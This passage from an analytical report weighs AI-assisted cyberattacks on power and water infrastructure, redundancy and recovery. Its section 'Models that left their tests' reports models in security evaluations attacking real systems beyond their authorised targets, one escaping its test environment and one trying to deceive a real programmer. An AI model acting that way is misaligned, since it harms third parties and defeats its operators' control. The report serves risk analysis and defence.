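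Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, had earlier entered an AI agent against more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour online industrial security contest that Dragos organised in 2025. By the company's account, the agent briefly led, solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth, although its operators stopped it halfway through. Much of the contest involved analysing malicious files and recorded network traffic, which is closer to a defender's work than to an attack on a running plant. Still, the result showed that AI could handle industrial material quickly at a time when models still did badly on longer attacks.

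### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

AISI tested the leading US models with their safeguards switched off. A member of the public who asks the same models for help with an attack may be refused, monitored and banned. Developers of open-weight models have no such control after release, because users can remove the safeguards and run the models on their own computers. Weak attackers can't build their own AI or easily get round a company's checks, so what they can do depends heavily on how soon open-weight models catch up with the leading ones.

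In mid-2026, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months during most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI measured the lag by finding the older closed model that each open model matched. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

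The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which made less progress than the others. At about a dollar a run, an attacker could afford to try a mediocre agent on thousands of small utilities, though this would work only if the agent could get into some of them.

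In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the next strong Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before its planned open release. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading US models, especially at writing exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks during the tests.

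| Model | Release | Open weights | Average steps on the corporate range, out of 32 | Complete runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | April 2026 | No | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models at the time of the Kimi K3 test | Before July 2026 | No | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

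Kimi K3's average was about the same as Opus 4.6's five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, open models would match it between January and April 2027. This forecast is weak because the lag was measured against systems from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made an unusually large jump. AISI warns that open models may not repeat that jump on the same schedule, and in July Kimi K3 was still well short of the level those two models had reached. The joint assessment didn't include the industrial range, so it gives no direct evidence of how an open model would perform there.

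### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented real case is still the January 2026 intrusion at the Mexican water utility, in Monterrey, where the AI identified the industrial system without being asked to, but failed to break into it. The intrusion was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, which the company Gambit Security uncovered. The intruders used Claude for most of the technical work, including planning and writing tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write it up in Spanish, according to Claw Times.

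This case gives reason for both reassurance and alarm. The AI tried to cross the boundary between office and plant and failed, but without AI, intruders who knew so little about OT might never have noticed what they had found. The failure is also out of date as evidence of what AI can do. It happened in January, three months before Mythos Preview, when the leading models could not finish either of AISI's first two ranges.

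In August, US agencies warned about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers, but no public evidence connects these scripts to an outage. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), the website The IT Nerd summarises an industry coalition's view that such scripts exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet. An attacker doesn't need anything like GPT-6 Astra to exploit these weaknesses, and the July water outages required only a crude method.

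AI has gone further in attacks outside infrastructure. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a large espionage campaign in 2025 that, according to Anthropic, AI conducted almost entirely by itself. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Once spies reach the data they want, they only have to copy it, but a saboteur at a power company still has to manipulate the physical process.

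For most of 2026, attacks did not increase as fast as the test results might suggest. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency blamed hacking software made for security testers, "cheap, capable open models" and illegally resold access to commercial models. None of the weaknesses involved were new. The NCSC thinks that AI leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics, as many small utilities do.

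According to the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. If that means attempted attacks, the forecast seems cautious after Monterrey. It is much harder to predict whether such attacks will cause outages and how long these will last.

### Models that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords or keys.

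Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though they had not tried to hide what they did. Claude also reviewed 9.2 million transcripts of past tests that an automatic filter had flagged, and this search turned up no other case as serious.

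Over four days in July, AISI ran 122 attempts on two ranges with seven models and found 19 actions that it had not authorised. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent, which is too many to dismiss as a freak event. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to deceive a real programmer. In another July incident, involving the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into a third party's working network, according to Booz Allen.

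These cases fall between ordered and undirected attacks, because people had told the models to hack but the models hacked the wrong targets. There is no sign that any of the models wanted to harm the real victims or had goals beyond finishing the test, so the incidents are weak evidence that an AI would choose to attack a power grid. They are better evidence that instructions and test boundaries do not reliably stop a capable hacking agent from attacking systems its operators never intended as targets.

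None of the incidents is known to have reached industrial equipment. But a model that strayed from a test into a badly protected water plant might accidentally stop a pump just by probing the network.

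## How well does redundancy contain an attack?

Redundancy usually stops a single failure from becoming an outage, and it shortens many of the outages it cannot prevent. Engineers designed most of it for storms, worn parts and human error, which seldom hit the main equipment and its backup at once. An attacker can target both, and the protection that remains then depends mainly on what the two share, such as a software supplier, a password or a telephone network.

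### What each layer can survive

Grid operators try to run the network so that it can lose any one line, transformer or power station without customers noticing. They call this the N-1 rule, N being the number of elements in service. They keep checking that if any line failed, its neighbours could carry the extra power. After a failure, they adjust the power flows, usually within about half an hour, so that the grid can withstand another. The rule suits failures that come one at a time. If three lines disconnect within a minute, operators may have no time to respond.

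Automatic protection acts faster than any operator. Relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and power stations disconnect themselves when the voltage or frequency leaves the range their equipment can withstand. If generation falls short, the frequency drops, and other relays cut off blocks of customers until supply and demand match again. Protection can therefore cause an outage, but it also keeps the outage short by preventing damage that would stop generators from restarting soon.

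Hazardous sites have separate safety systems that still work when the ordinary controls have failed. They also protect against hackers, as long as the hackers can't reach both systems. The intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers, but they could not have reprogrammed a spring-loaded relief valve, because it has no software.

Segmentation limits how far an intruder can spread, but it fails when a single account or maintenance link gives access to several parts of the network.

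Operators can switch to manual control when the computers are unusable but the pumps and breakers still work. This requires enough people who know the sites to reach every one, and a way for them to talk to each other. It is also risky. After the 2016 attack in Kyiv, operators closed breakers by hand without a full view of the grid, which put equipment in danger, according to the Congressional Research Service.

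Spare equipment replaces parts that crews can't repair. A utility can store a few spare pumps, but large power transformers are harder to stock because they can weigh hundreds of tonnes and manufacturers build most of them to order.

If the whole grid goes down, operators have to restart it, but most power stations need electricity to start. A few, such as some hydroelectric plants, can start without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Operators use these plants to power small, separate sections of the grid, gradually add customers and other power stations, and then join the sections together. A neighbouring country's grid can also supply the first power if it is still running.

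### Why a third backup barely helps

Suppose a water plant has two identical controllers for one pump, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent.

But some failures have a shared cause, such as a power surge, a bad software version or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Let b be the fraction of each controller's failures that come from shared causes. A shared cause then disables both controllers with probability bp. Each controller also has a chance of (1 − b)p of failing for its own reasons, so the chance of losing both is approximately:

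P = (1 − b)²p² + bp

With b at 10 percent, the first term is 0.008 percent and the second is 0.1 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent controllers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

A third identical controller shrinks the first term to almost nothing but leaves the second unchanged, so the risk falls only from 0.108 to 0.100 percent. Replacing the second controller with a different make would reduce the risk much more. If that cut b to 2 percent, the risk would be about 0.03 percent with only two controllers.

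| Invented example | p | b | Two controllers fail together | Three fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults with no shared cause | 1% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Faults, identical controllers | 1% | 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Faults, different makes | 1% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Attack, identical controllers | 20% | 90% | 18% | 18% |

The last row covers an attack. Here p is the chance that the attack works on one controller, and b is high because a method that works on one controller will probably work on an identical one. The second controller therefore hardly reduces the risk.

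This model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every controller. It is also hard to choose b for an attack. Engineers can estimate b for ordinary faults from maintenance records, but a competent attacker deliberately searches for a weakness that two controllers share.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The blackout affected nearly 60 million people, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers at UKERC. The Spanish government assigned more than 75 people to check whether a cyberattack was the cause, in what the energy minister called the country's largest ever cybersecurity investigation (Government of Spain, 2025). They found no evidence that hackers had caused the blackout, but they did find security gaps that could matter in future.

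The grid was already having trouble with high voltage that morning. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, had scheduled ten thermal power stations to help control it, but one became unavailable the evening before and the company did not replace it for midday. Soon after noon, the grid's power and voltage began to swing. Operators calmed the swings with their standard measures, but these also raised the voltage. They called for another power station in the south, but it needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed long before it was ready.

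The sequence below draws on the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and on the Spanish government's account. The restoration times come from Red Eléctrica (2025) and the trade site Power Peak Digest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar power disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects in Badajoz |
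| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The grid collapses |
| 12:43 | First substation live again, using power from France |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 00:22, 29 April | Portugal's transmission grid restored |
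| 04:00 | All Spanish transmission substations live |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand supplied |

The first three events took out about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. That was roughly 8 percent of Spain's load, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW. European grid operators keep reserves for a sudden loss of about 3,000 MW, so the grid should have survived if the missing power had been the only problem.

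Voltage was the bigger problem. Many of the power stations had been helping to hold it down, so each one that disconnected raised it further and caused others to disconnect. High voltage was a common cause of failure across hundreds of kilometres, so having many different owners didn't protect the wind and solar farms. Some protective devices also disconnected their plants when they shouldn't have. Near the end, Spain lost 15 gigawatts in five seconds, according to Euronews (2025).

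The backup measures were unsuited to this kind of failure. Relays automatically cut off customers, as designed, but this is meant to correct a shortage of power. It also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Spain had shunt reactors, which can lower the voltage, but about 42 percent of their capacity was disconnected when the cascade began. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time.

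One important layer did work: the connections to France disconnected automatically, and the rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a small area of south-west France. Ten minutes later, France was supplying the first Spanish substation. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that during the restart, some black-start units failed to start and several distribution companies and large customers had trouble communicating. Even so, restoring the transmission grid took only about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, though some customers waited longer.

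The blackout is good evidence that a modern grid can collapse in about half a minute, too fast for people to intervene, and that it can recover within a day if its equipment is intact. Hackers who found a grid in such a poor state might bring it down by disconnecting a fairly small share of its generation. To keep it down for weeks, they would also have to destroy equipment or repeatedly disrupt the restart. Countries already have to recover from ordinary failures. UKERC quotes the engineer Keith Bell as saying that one or two major power outages happen somewhere in the world in an average year.

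### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required the program to check 21 pieces of data when it had only 20. Computers crashed when the program tried to read the missing one.

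CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, based on the times in the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. By then it had reached about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 5,500 flights.

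A spare server didn't help if it ran the same program and had taken the same update, so b in the formula was close to 1.

CrowdStrike's own checks had a similar weakness, because several stages of testing missed the same error. The test cases accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. The software that checked new updates was written on the mistaken assumption that the program would receive all 21 items. CrowdStrike also sent the update out widely without first trying it on a small group of customers. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they install updates.

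Although the fault damaged nothing, recovery was slow because technicians had to repair most machines one by one. Several US states restored core operations within 24 hours but needed up to a week to fix every computer, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. CrowdStrike said about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

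Power and water utilities seem to have largely avoided the disruption. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) lists emergency services, government, healthcare and transport as the affected sectors of US critical infrastructure. The grid operators for New York and for much of the central United States told Public Power Current that their operations were normal.

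A commentary on the industry site Energy Central credits the outcome to US grid security rules, which require utilities to test updates before installing them. The news broke while utilities were still waiting to install. The commentary adds that control centres have full backups and that staff must practise switching to them every year. This is one writer's explanation, but it fits the outcome. If it is right, updating slowly has a benefit, although it also leaves known flaws open for longer.

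An attacker who controlled the same update system would have had no reason to withdraw the update and could have done worse than crash the computers. But the utilities that did not install updates automatically would still have had some time to hear about it.

### Ukraine's grid under bombardment

Spain's equipment was intact when the power went out, whereas Ukraine shows how far a grid can keep running with damaged equipment. The Congressional Research Service counted nearly 600 Russian attacks on electricity infrastructure in the year after the invasion of February 2022, most of them on the network rather than on power stations. By early 2023, missiles and drones had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in government-held territory. Available generating capacity fell from 37.6 gigawatts to 13.6 by the end of 2022, then rose to 18.3 by April 2023.

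People in Ukraine endured long blackouts, but the grid never collapsed beyond recovery. This was partly luck, because Ukraine had inherited a grid that Soviet planners built for much heavier industry. Ukrainian officials said the system had backups throughout and several supply routes to every city. They may have exaggerated, because the International Energy Agency had found before the war that weak transmission lines limited the output of some nuclear plants.

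Preparation also mattered a great deal. Ukrenergo, the grid operator, had stockpiled spare equipment, built reserve control centres and modelled how the grid would run at different levels of destruction. It says that crews cut the time to install a large transformer from the usual two or three months to three or four days. Starlink satellite internet helped restore power on at least one occasion when ground communications were down. By February 2023, Ukraine could import about 700 MW through its connection to the European grid, roughly the output of one coal plant.

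The grid also kept running because demand had fallen by about 40 percent soon after the invasion, as millions of people fled and much of the economy stopped. The fall in demand freed some capacity, but few people would call that resilience. The Congressional Research Service judges that small margins often determined whether the grid kept running or collapsed.

No cyberattack has caused nearly this much destruction, and Ukrainian defenders quickly stopped a cyberattack on nine substations in April 2022. Ukraine's experience is therefore strong evidence that a cyberattack would not easily shut down a prepared country's electricity for months.

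Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence about countries that lack its years of practice and donated equipment. The Congressional Research Service notes that US exercises often begin with a fully working grid and treat the emergency as a single event. These exercises give less practice in running a grid that has already lost some equipment and is still losing more. If an attack used a flaw in equipment sold worldwide, potential donors might also need their spares at home.

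### What weakens the backups

The most obvious danger to redundancy is a shared supplier. An hour before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia attacked the satellite network of the American company Viasat to disrupt communications there. The attack also affected wind turbines in Germany that depended on the same network. Remote management creates a similar weakness. If a contractor manages thirty small water plants with one set of login details, an attacker who steals those details could get into all thirty.

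Infrastructure systems also depend on each other. Telephone networks need electricity, and crews rely on telephones to restore it. Water pumps need power, and many power stations need cooling water. During the Iberian blackout, mobile and internet services failed while grid crews were trying to coordinate the restart. Klaus Kaschnitz, a leader of the European investigation, wants telecommunications to keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Twenty-four hours would have covered the whole Iberian restart, but would not cover a restart that hackers repeatedly interrupted.

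This dependence makes combined attacks hard to assess. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, warn that physical, operational and digital failures can make each other worse. A utility might cope with a day without power at its substations or a day without its control network, but not both at once. Testing its plans for each failure separately would not reveal this.

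Large transformers are the spare parts that planners worry about most. During the bombardment, Ukrenergo found them hard to buy anywhere, and its head concluded that "no one is ready." The smaller transformers used in local distribution were also scarce. In December 2022, US power executives reported waiting more than a year for new ones, compared with three months in 2020, and paying two or three times as much. In 2023, federal auditors found that the US Department of Energy still lacked concrete objectives and deadlines for its work on stockpiling large transformers.

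However, a shortage of transformers prolongs an outage only if the attack destroys some. Opening breakers doesn't do that, but disabling protective relays could. The hackers who attacked Kyiv's grid in 2016 apparently tried to disable them.

Redundancy also depends on staff, which is easy to overlook. Remote control lets a utility run many sites with few people, and after some years it may have nobody left who has ever run a pumping station by hand. One city can run its sites by hand for a while, as Plymouth did in July 2026. But a regional attack would require every utility to do so on the same day, and neighbours that would normally lend crews would need them for their own sites.

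### Different equipment, hard limits and practice

The formula favours diversity, because two makes of controller with separate software and separate logins are much less likely to fall to the same attack. But diversity is expensive, since the plant has to stock two sets of spares, train its staff on both makes and fix two sets of flaws. Two brands may even contain the same software component, in which case they are much less diverse than they appear.

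AI is also likely to reduce the benefit. Diversity protects a plant largely by making the attacker do the work twice, and the Booz Allen tests suggest that a capable AI makes the second round easier. Diverse controllers would still slow an attack and create more chances to notice it, but a utility can't count on an unusual brand to keep an AI out.

Physical limits remain more effective during an attack. A float switch wired directly to a pump can stop it when the tank is full, whatever the PLC commands. A chlorine pump can be too small to deliver a dangerous dose, even if a hacker controls it. Such devices protect people and equipment, which shortens an outage, but they don't keep the service running, because an attacker can still turn the pump off.

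The Iberian blackout showed that manual operation can be far too slow, and heise online reports that the investigators want automation to replace manual intervention in the grid. But more automation means more software to attack, so security specialists have good reason to want to keep manual control.

The two aims are compatible if each applies to the right stage. In the first minute, only automatic equipment can save the grid, and it can respond to the voltage at its own site without receiving commands over a network. In the hours afterwards, operators may not trust their computers, so they need people who can run the substations. Kaschnitz also recommends more black-start tests, which seems wise after units in Spain failed to start when they were needed.

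### Is a fragmented grid safer?

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out that the thousands of US power plants are spread over three largely independent grids. An attacker who has to study each plant separately would face an enormous job. Stockton (2025) argues in *Surfing the Wave* that solar panels and batteries could make it harder still, because spreading generation and control more widely would multiply the targets an enemy has to disrupt. The country has over five million solar-powered systems. Some advanced batteries may also help restart parts of the grid after a blackout.

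Yet Stockton also thinks the same changes create dire vulnerabilities, and that the grid's transformation "is accelerating precisely where its security is weakest." Companies called aggregators remotely control large numbers of small solar and battery systems, and typically have little or no cybersecurity expertise. If a few companies can switch off large groups of the five million solar systems, an attacker could disable many of them without attacking each one separately. A flaw in widely used equipment could also let an attacker disable many systems across several regions.

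Dependence on a shared system can make widespread failure much more likely without changing the average damage. Suppose that 100 small utilities each have a 10 percent chance of losing service in an attack. On average, ten lose it. If their failures are independent, the chance of 30 or more losing service is less than one in ten million. If all 100 depend on one remote management system, and the attack succeeds only by breaking into that system, the average is still ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 lose service at once.

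The number of different systems that a grid's owners depend on is a better measure of how hard the grid is to attack than the number of owners. It is probably also much smaller, though nobody has published a reliable count. How much an attacker needs to hit also depends on how stable the grid is at the time. Spain's grid was already unstable on the day it collapsed, after losing generation equal to about 8 percent of its load.

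Small operators can't fix this alone. A small town will usually buy the same cheap equipment and hire the same contractor as its neighbours, which is sensible for the town even though it's bad for the region. Stockton wants regulators to require operators of small solar and battery systems to use only products that meet government and industry security guidelines. When he wrote in 2025, most US states had no enforceable cybersecurity rules for such systems.

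## What would a long, nationwide attack require?

To leave much of a country without electricity for a week, an attacker would have to hit dozens or hundreds of sites at about the same time and then delay repairs. No cyberattack has come close to this. A few governments may already be able to do it, so much of the argument about AI is over whether it could enable anyone else to do it too.

### The $100 billion blackout

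In July 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* He estimates that a cyberattack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That would be about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

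The comparison holds up. In Ukraine in 2015, about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A hundred million people without power for a week would lose 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. A customer is usually a household or a business, so counting people instead would lower the ratio, to about 5,000 if each customer stood for two and a half people. But some customers got power back sooner than six hours, which raises the ratio.

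Accidents have come much closer than hackers to causing disruption on the scale GovAI describes. Even if all 60 million people in the Iberian blackout had been without power until seven the next morning, the total would have been about 1.1 billion person-hours, a fifteenth of GovAI's figure.

GovAI's figures imply that a power outage costs about $6 per person per hour, or $143 per person per day. This is plausible, since it is somewhat more than half of US daily economic output per person. At that rate, an outage would cause $10 billion of damage if it left 100 million people without power for 17 hours, or 10 million for a week.

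| Event | Who lost power | For how long | Total hours without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | 1.35 million |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 (an accident) | Nearly 60 million people | Up to about 18 hours | 1.1 billion at most |
| A $10 billion attack, at the same cost per hour | 100 million people | 17 hours | 1.7 billion |
| GovAI's $100 billion attack | 100 million people | 168 hours | 16.8 billion |

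GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier. One reason may be that an attacker who could trigger a large enough collapse might do that much damage without having to sustain it. At a constant rate, the damage would reach $10 billion in seventeen hours, about as long as Spain needed to restore its transmission grid with nobody interfering. The constant rate is a simplification, because water, fuel and medicines may be running short by the fifth day, so the later hours of a long blackout could cost more than the first ones. The dollar figure also excludes the deaths that a week without power in January would cause.

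GovAI looked at two ways of reaching the full $100 billion. An attacker could physically damage critical grid equipment, or set off a cascading blackout and then keep the grid from recovering. In GovAI's view, attackers mostly lack the operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither route depends on a single narrow technical skill that AI might suddenly supply.

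That finding affects how AI companies decide when to add safeguards. They tend to test a model for one dangerous skill and add safeguards when it appears, but GovAI concludes that the ability to carry out the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards specific to it. An AI that let fairly unskilled people carry out the attack would probably also create more serious dangers in other fields. The strongest states may already be able to do it, so it is unclear how much AI would increase the chance that they try. GovAI thinks the $10 billion attack may be a more useful warning line, though this is not a prediction that the larger attack won't happen.

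In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a comparable scenario called *Business Blackout*. In it, hackers attack power generators in the eastern US grid and leave 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, without power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scenario's usual loss figure is about $243 billion. Insurance Journal reported possible insurance claims of more than $70 billion and losses of as much as $1 trillion, though the trillion-dollar figure comes from an extreme version of the scenario.

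Even $243 billion works out to about $2,600 per person affected, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's analysis. At GovAI's cost per day, reaching that figure would require everyone affected to be without power for 18 days. So the Lloyd's scenario must involve a longer outage, a higher cost per hour, or both. A severe case that is merely possible is useful to insurers, who need to know how large losses could get, but it is much weaker evidence of what an attacker could bring about.

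### Which attackers could manage what

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on smaller attacks. Murray and Quarks work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and their team built nine models of different crimes and sabotage operations. Each multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

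The attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The types of attacker come from RAND's scale of "operational capacity".

| Tier | Typical attacker | Example in the models |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Redirecting a company's invoice payments |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with purchased passwords |
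| OC3 | About ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million | Ransomware |
| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution, such as a state hacking group | Sabotaging an electricity utility |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Stealing weapons designs |

The attackers in both electricity models are OC4. The smaller attack targets a regional utility with about 500,000 customers, tens of thousands of whom lose power for between a few hours and a few days. In the larger one, the attackers open breakers at about 30 substations of a multi-state utility, and around a million of its seven to nine million customers lose power.

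A million customers might be 2.5 million people. To reach GovAI's 100 million, an attacker would need about forty attacks of that size to succeed at once, and would then have to keep the power off in all of those places for a week. The two studies' cost figures are also somewhat hard to reconcile. At GovAI's rate, a day without power for 2.5 million people costs about $360 million, but the attackers in the larger model want to do billions of dollars of damage. To do that much, they would have to keep the power off for about a week or break something expensive.

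Murray and colleagues then asked how each quantity would change with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that could solve every task in two standard hacking tests. The estimates for the large utility were based on the assumption that the 2025 models could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that the more capable AI probably could. With the more capable AI, the estimated number of groups attacking large utilities grew more than the number attacking small ones, but the estimated number of successful attacks grew less for large utilities than for small ones.

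These results are tentative. Nine human experts gave estimates for one ransomware model, but the estimates for the electricity models came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five cybersecurity experts. Where both kinds of estimate were available, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. The models also leave out anything defenders might do in response. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right. The models' 2025 level of AI is also out of date, because it predates Mythos Preview.

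### A hundred targets at once

Coordination is hard if the attacker needs every target to fail, because even a team that usually succeeds at single attacks is likely to miss at least one target when there are many. Suppose a plan involves 100 sites, and each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The plan would almost certainly fail, since the chance that all 100 attempts succeed is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent.

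Redundancy also helps an attacker, who can prepare more targets than the attack needs. Suppose the attacker prepares 130 sites and needs to succeed at any 70 of them. On average 117 attempts succeed, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so fewer than 70 successes is practically impossible.

| Chance of success at each site | All of 100 sites | Any 70 of 130 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Practically zero | About 0.1% |
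| 50% | Practically zero | About 21% |
| 60% | Practically zero | More than 90% |
| 90% | About 0.003% | Practically certain |

In the table, a moderate improvement at each site, from a 40 to a 60 percent chance of success, raises the whole plan's chance from one in a thousand to more than nine in ten. This is worrying because, if AI brings a similar improvement, tests that measure one break-in at a time could show steady progress while a large attack abruptly becomes feasible.

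Real grids lie somewhere between the two columns. A cascade doesn't require any particular list of sites, as the Iberian blackout showed. But some substations and power stations matter far more than others, and an attacker who wants to prevent a restart has to target the few plants that can start without outside power. The attempts also aren't really independent, because if the attacker uses one method everywhere, a single software update can ruin most of the plan overnight.

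Spare targets also make secrecy harder. If each site has a 2 percent chance of noticing the intruders during the months of preparation, the chance that none of 130 sites notices is 0.98¹³⁰, about 7 percent, so at least one site would very probably discover them before the attack. How much that discovery harms the attack depends on whether the defenders recognise a wider campaign and can find the rest of it. US agencies, for example, exposed Volt Typhoon years ago and may still not have removed it completely.

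The attacker also needs working access to enough sites on the chosen day, but stolen access can disappear at any time. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, having to plan and synchronise cyber operations well in advance can hinder strategic military aims. Moving 130 break-ins forward by a day is much harder than moving an air raid, because the break-ins depend on the state of somebody else's network.

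### Keeping the power off

An attacker can spend years preparing the first attack, but any later ones have to get past defenders who have probably disconnected remote access and changed passwords. Investigators can also study the programs the attacker used on the first day and warn utilities that are still running.

If operators can restart the grid in about a day, an attacker who wants to keep it down for a week has to bring it down six more times. If each new attack has an even chance of working, the chance that all six work is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. To have an even chance of keeping the grid down all week, the attacker would need each new attack to have an 89 percent chance of working, even while losing ways into the system.

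This result depends heavily on the speed of the restart. Spain restarted its grid in 16 hours, with help from France and with its equipment intact. British planners allow for a much slower restart in the UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry in the national risk register. Small pockets of customers would get intermittent power within a few hours, and a significant share of demand would return within a few days, but full restoration could take up to a week. Damage could delay some critical services for months, and a sophisticated cyberattack could slow the recovery further. If a restart took five days without interference, one well-timed interruption might stretch the blackout to a week, so the attacker would need far less persistence.

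An attacker who destroys equipment can cause a long outage without having to keep undoing the repair crews' work. A ruined transformer stays out of service even after the attacker has lost all access, and replacements are scarce. But this kind of attack is harder to prepare, because the attacker has to defeat the protective equipment and predict the effect on particular machines, at enough sites to disrupt the whole country.

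An attacker could also target the systems used to restore power. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), the former US defence secretary Leon Panetta worries that AI will help adversaries break into utilities faster, turn off the power and perhaps disable the backup systems too. Disabling these would be more efficient than attacking the whole grid repeatedly, because a country has fewer restart plants and control centres than substations, but fewer sites are also easier to guard. Utilities can staff some of this equipment and keep it off the network altogether.

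Lohn also points out that human operators are a barrier that a hacker can't cross digitally, and that they help a system recover. If utilities let AI run more of their equipment, they could lose some of both advantages, and the AI would give hackers another target.

Defenders also have a coordination problem. CSIS thinks the US government's handling of smaller cyberattacks shows that its agencies need to work together better, and it wants a lead agency with more authority, such as CISA, for large attacks. Hundreds of utilities asking for the same crews and advice would strain any such arrangement.

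### Does AI end the shortage of experts?

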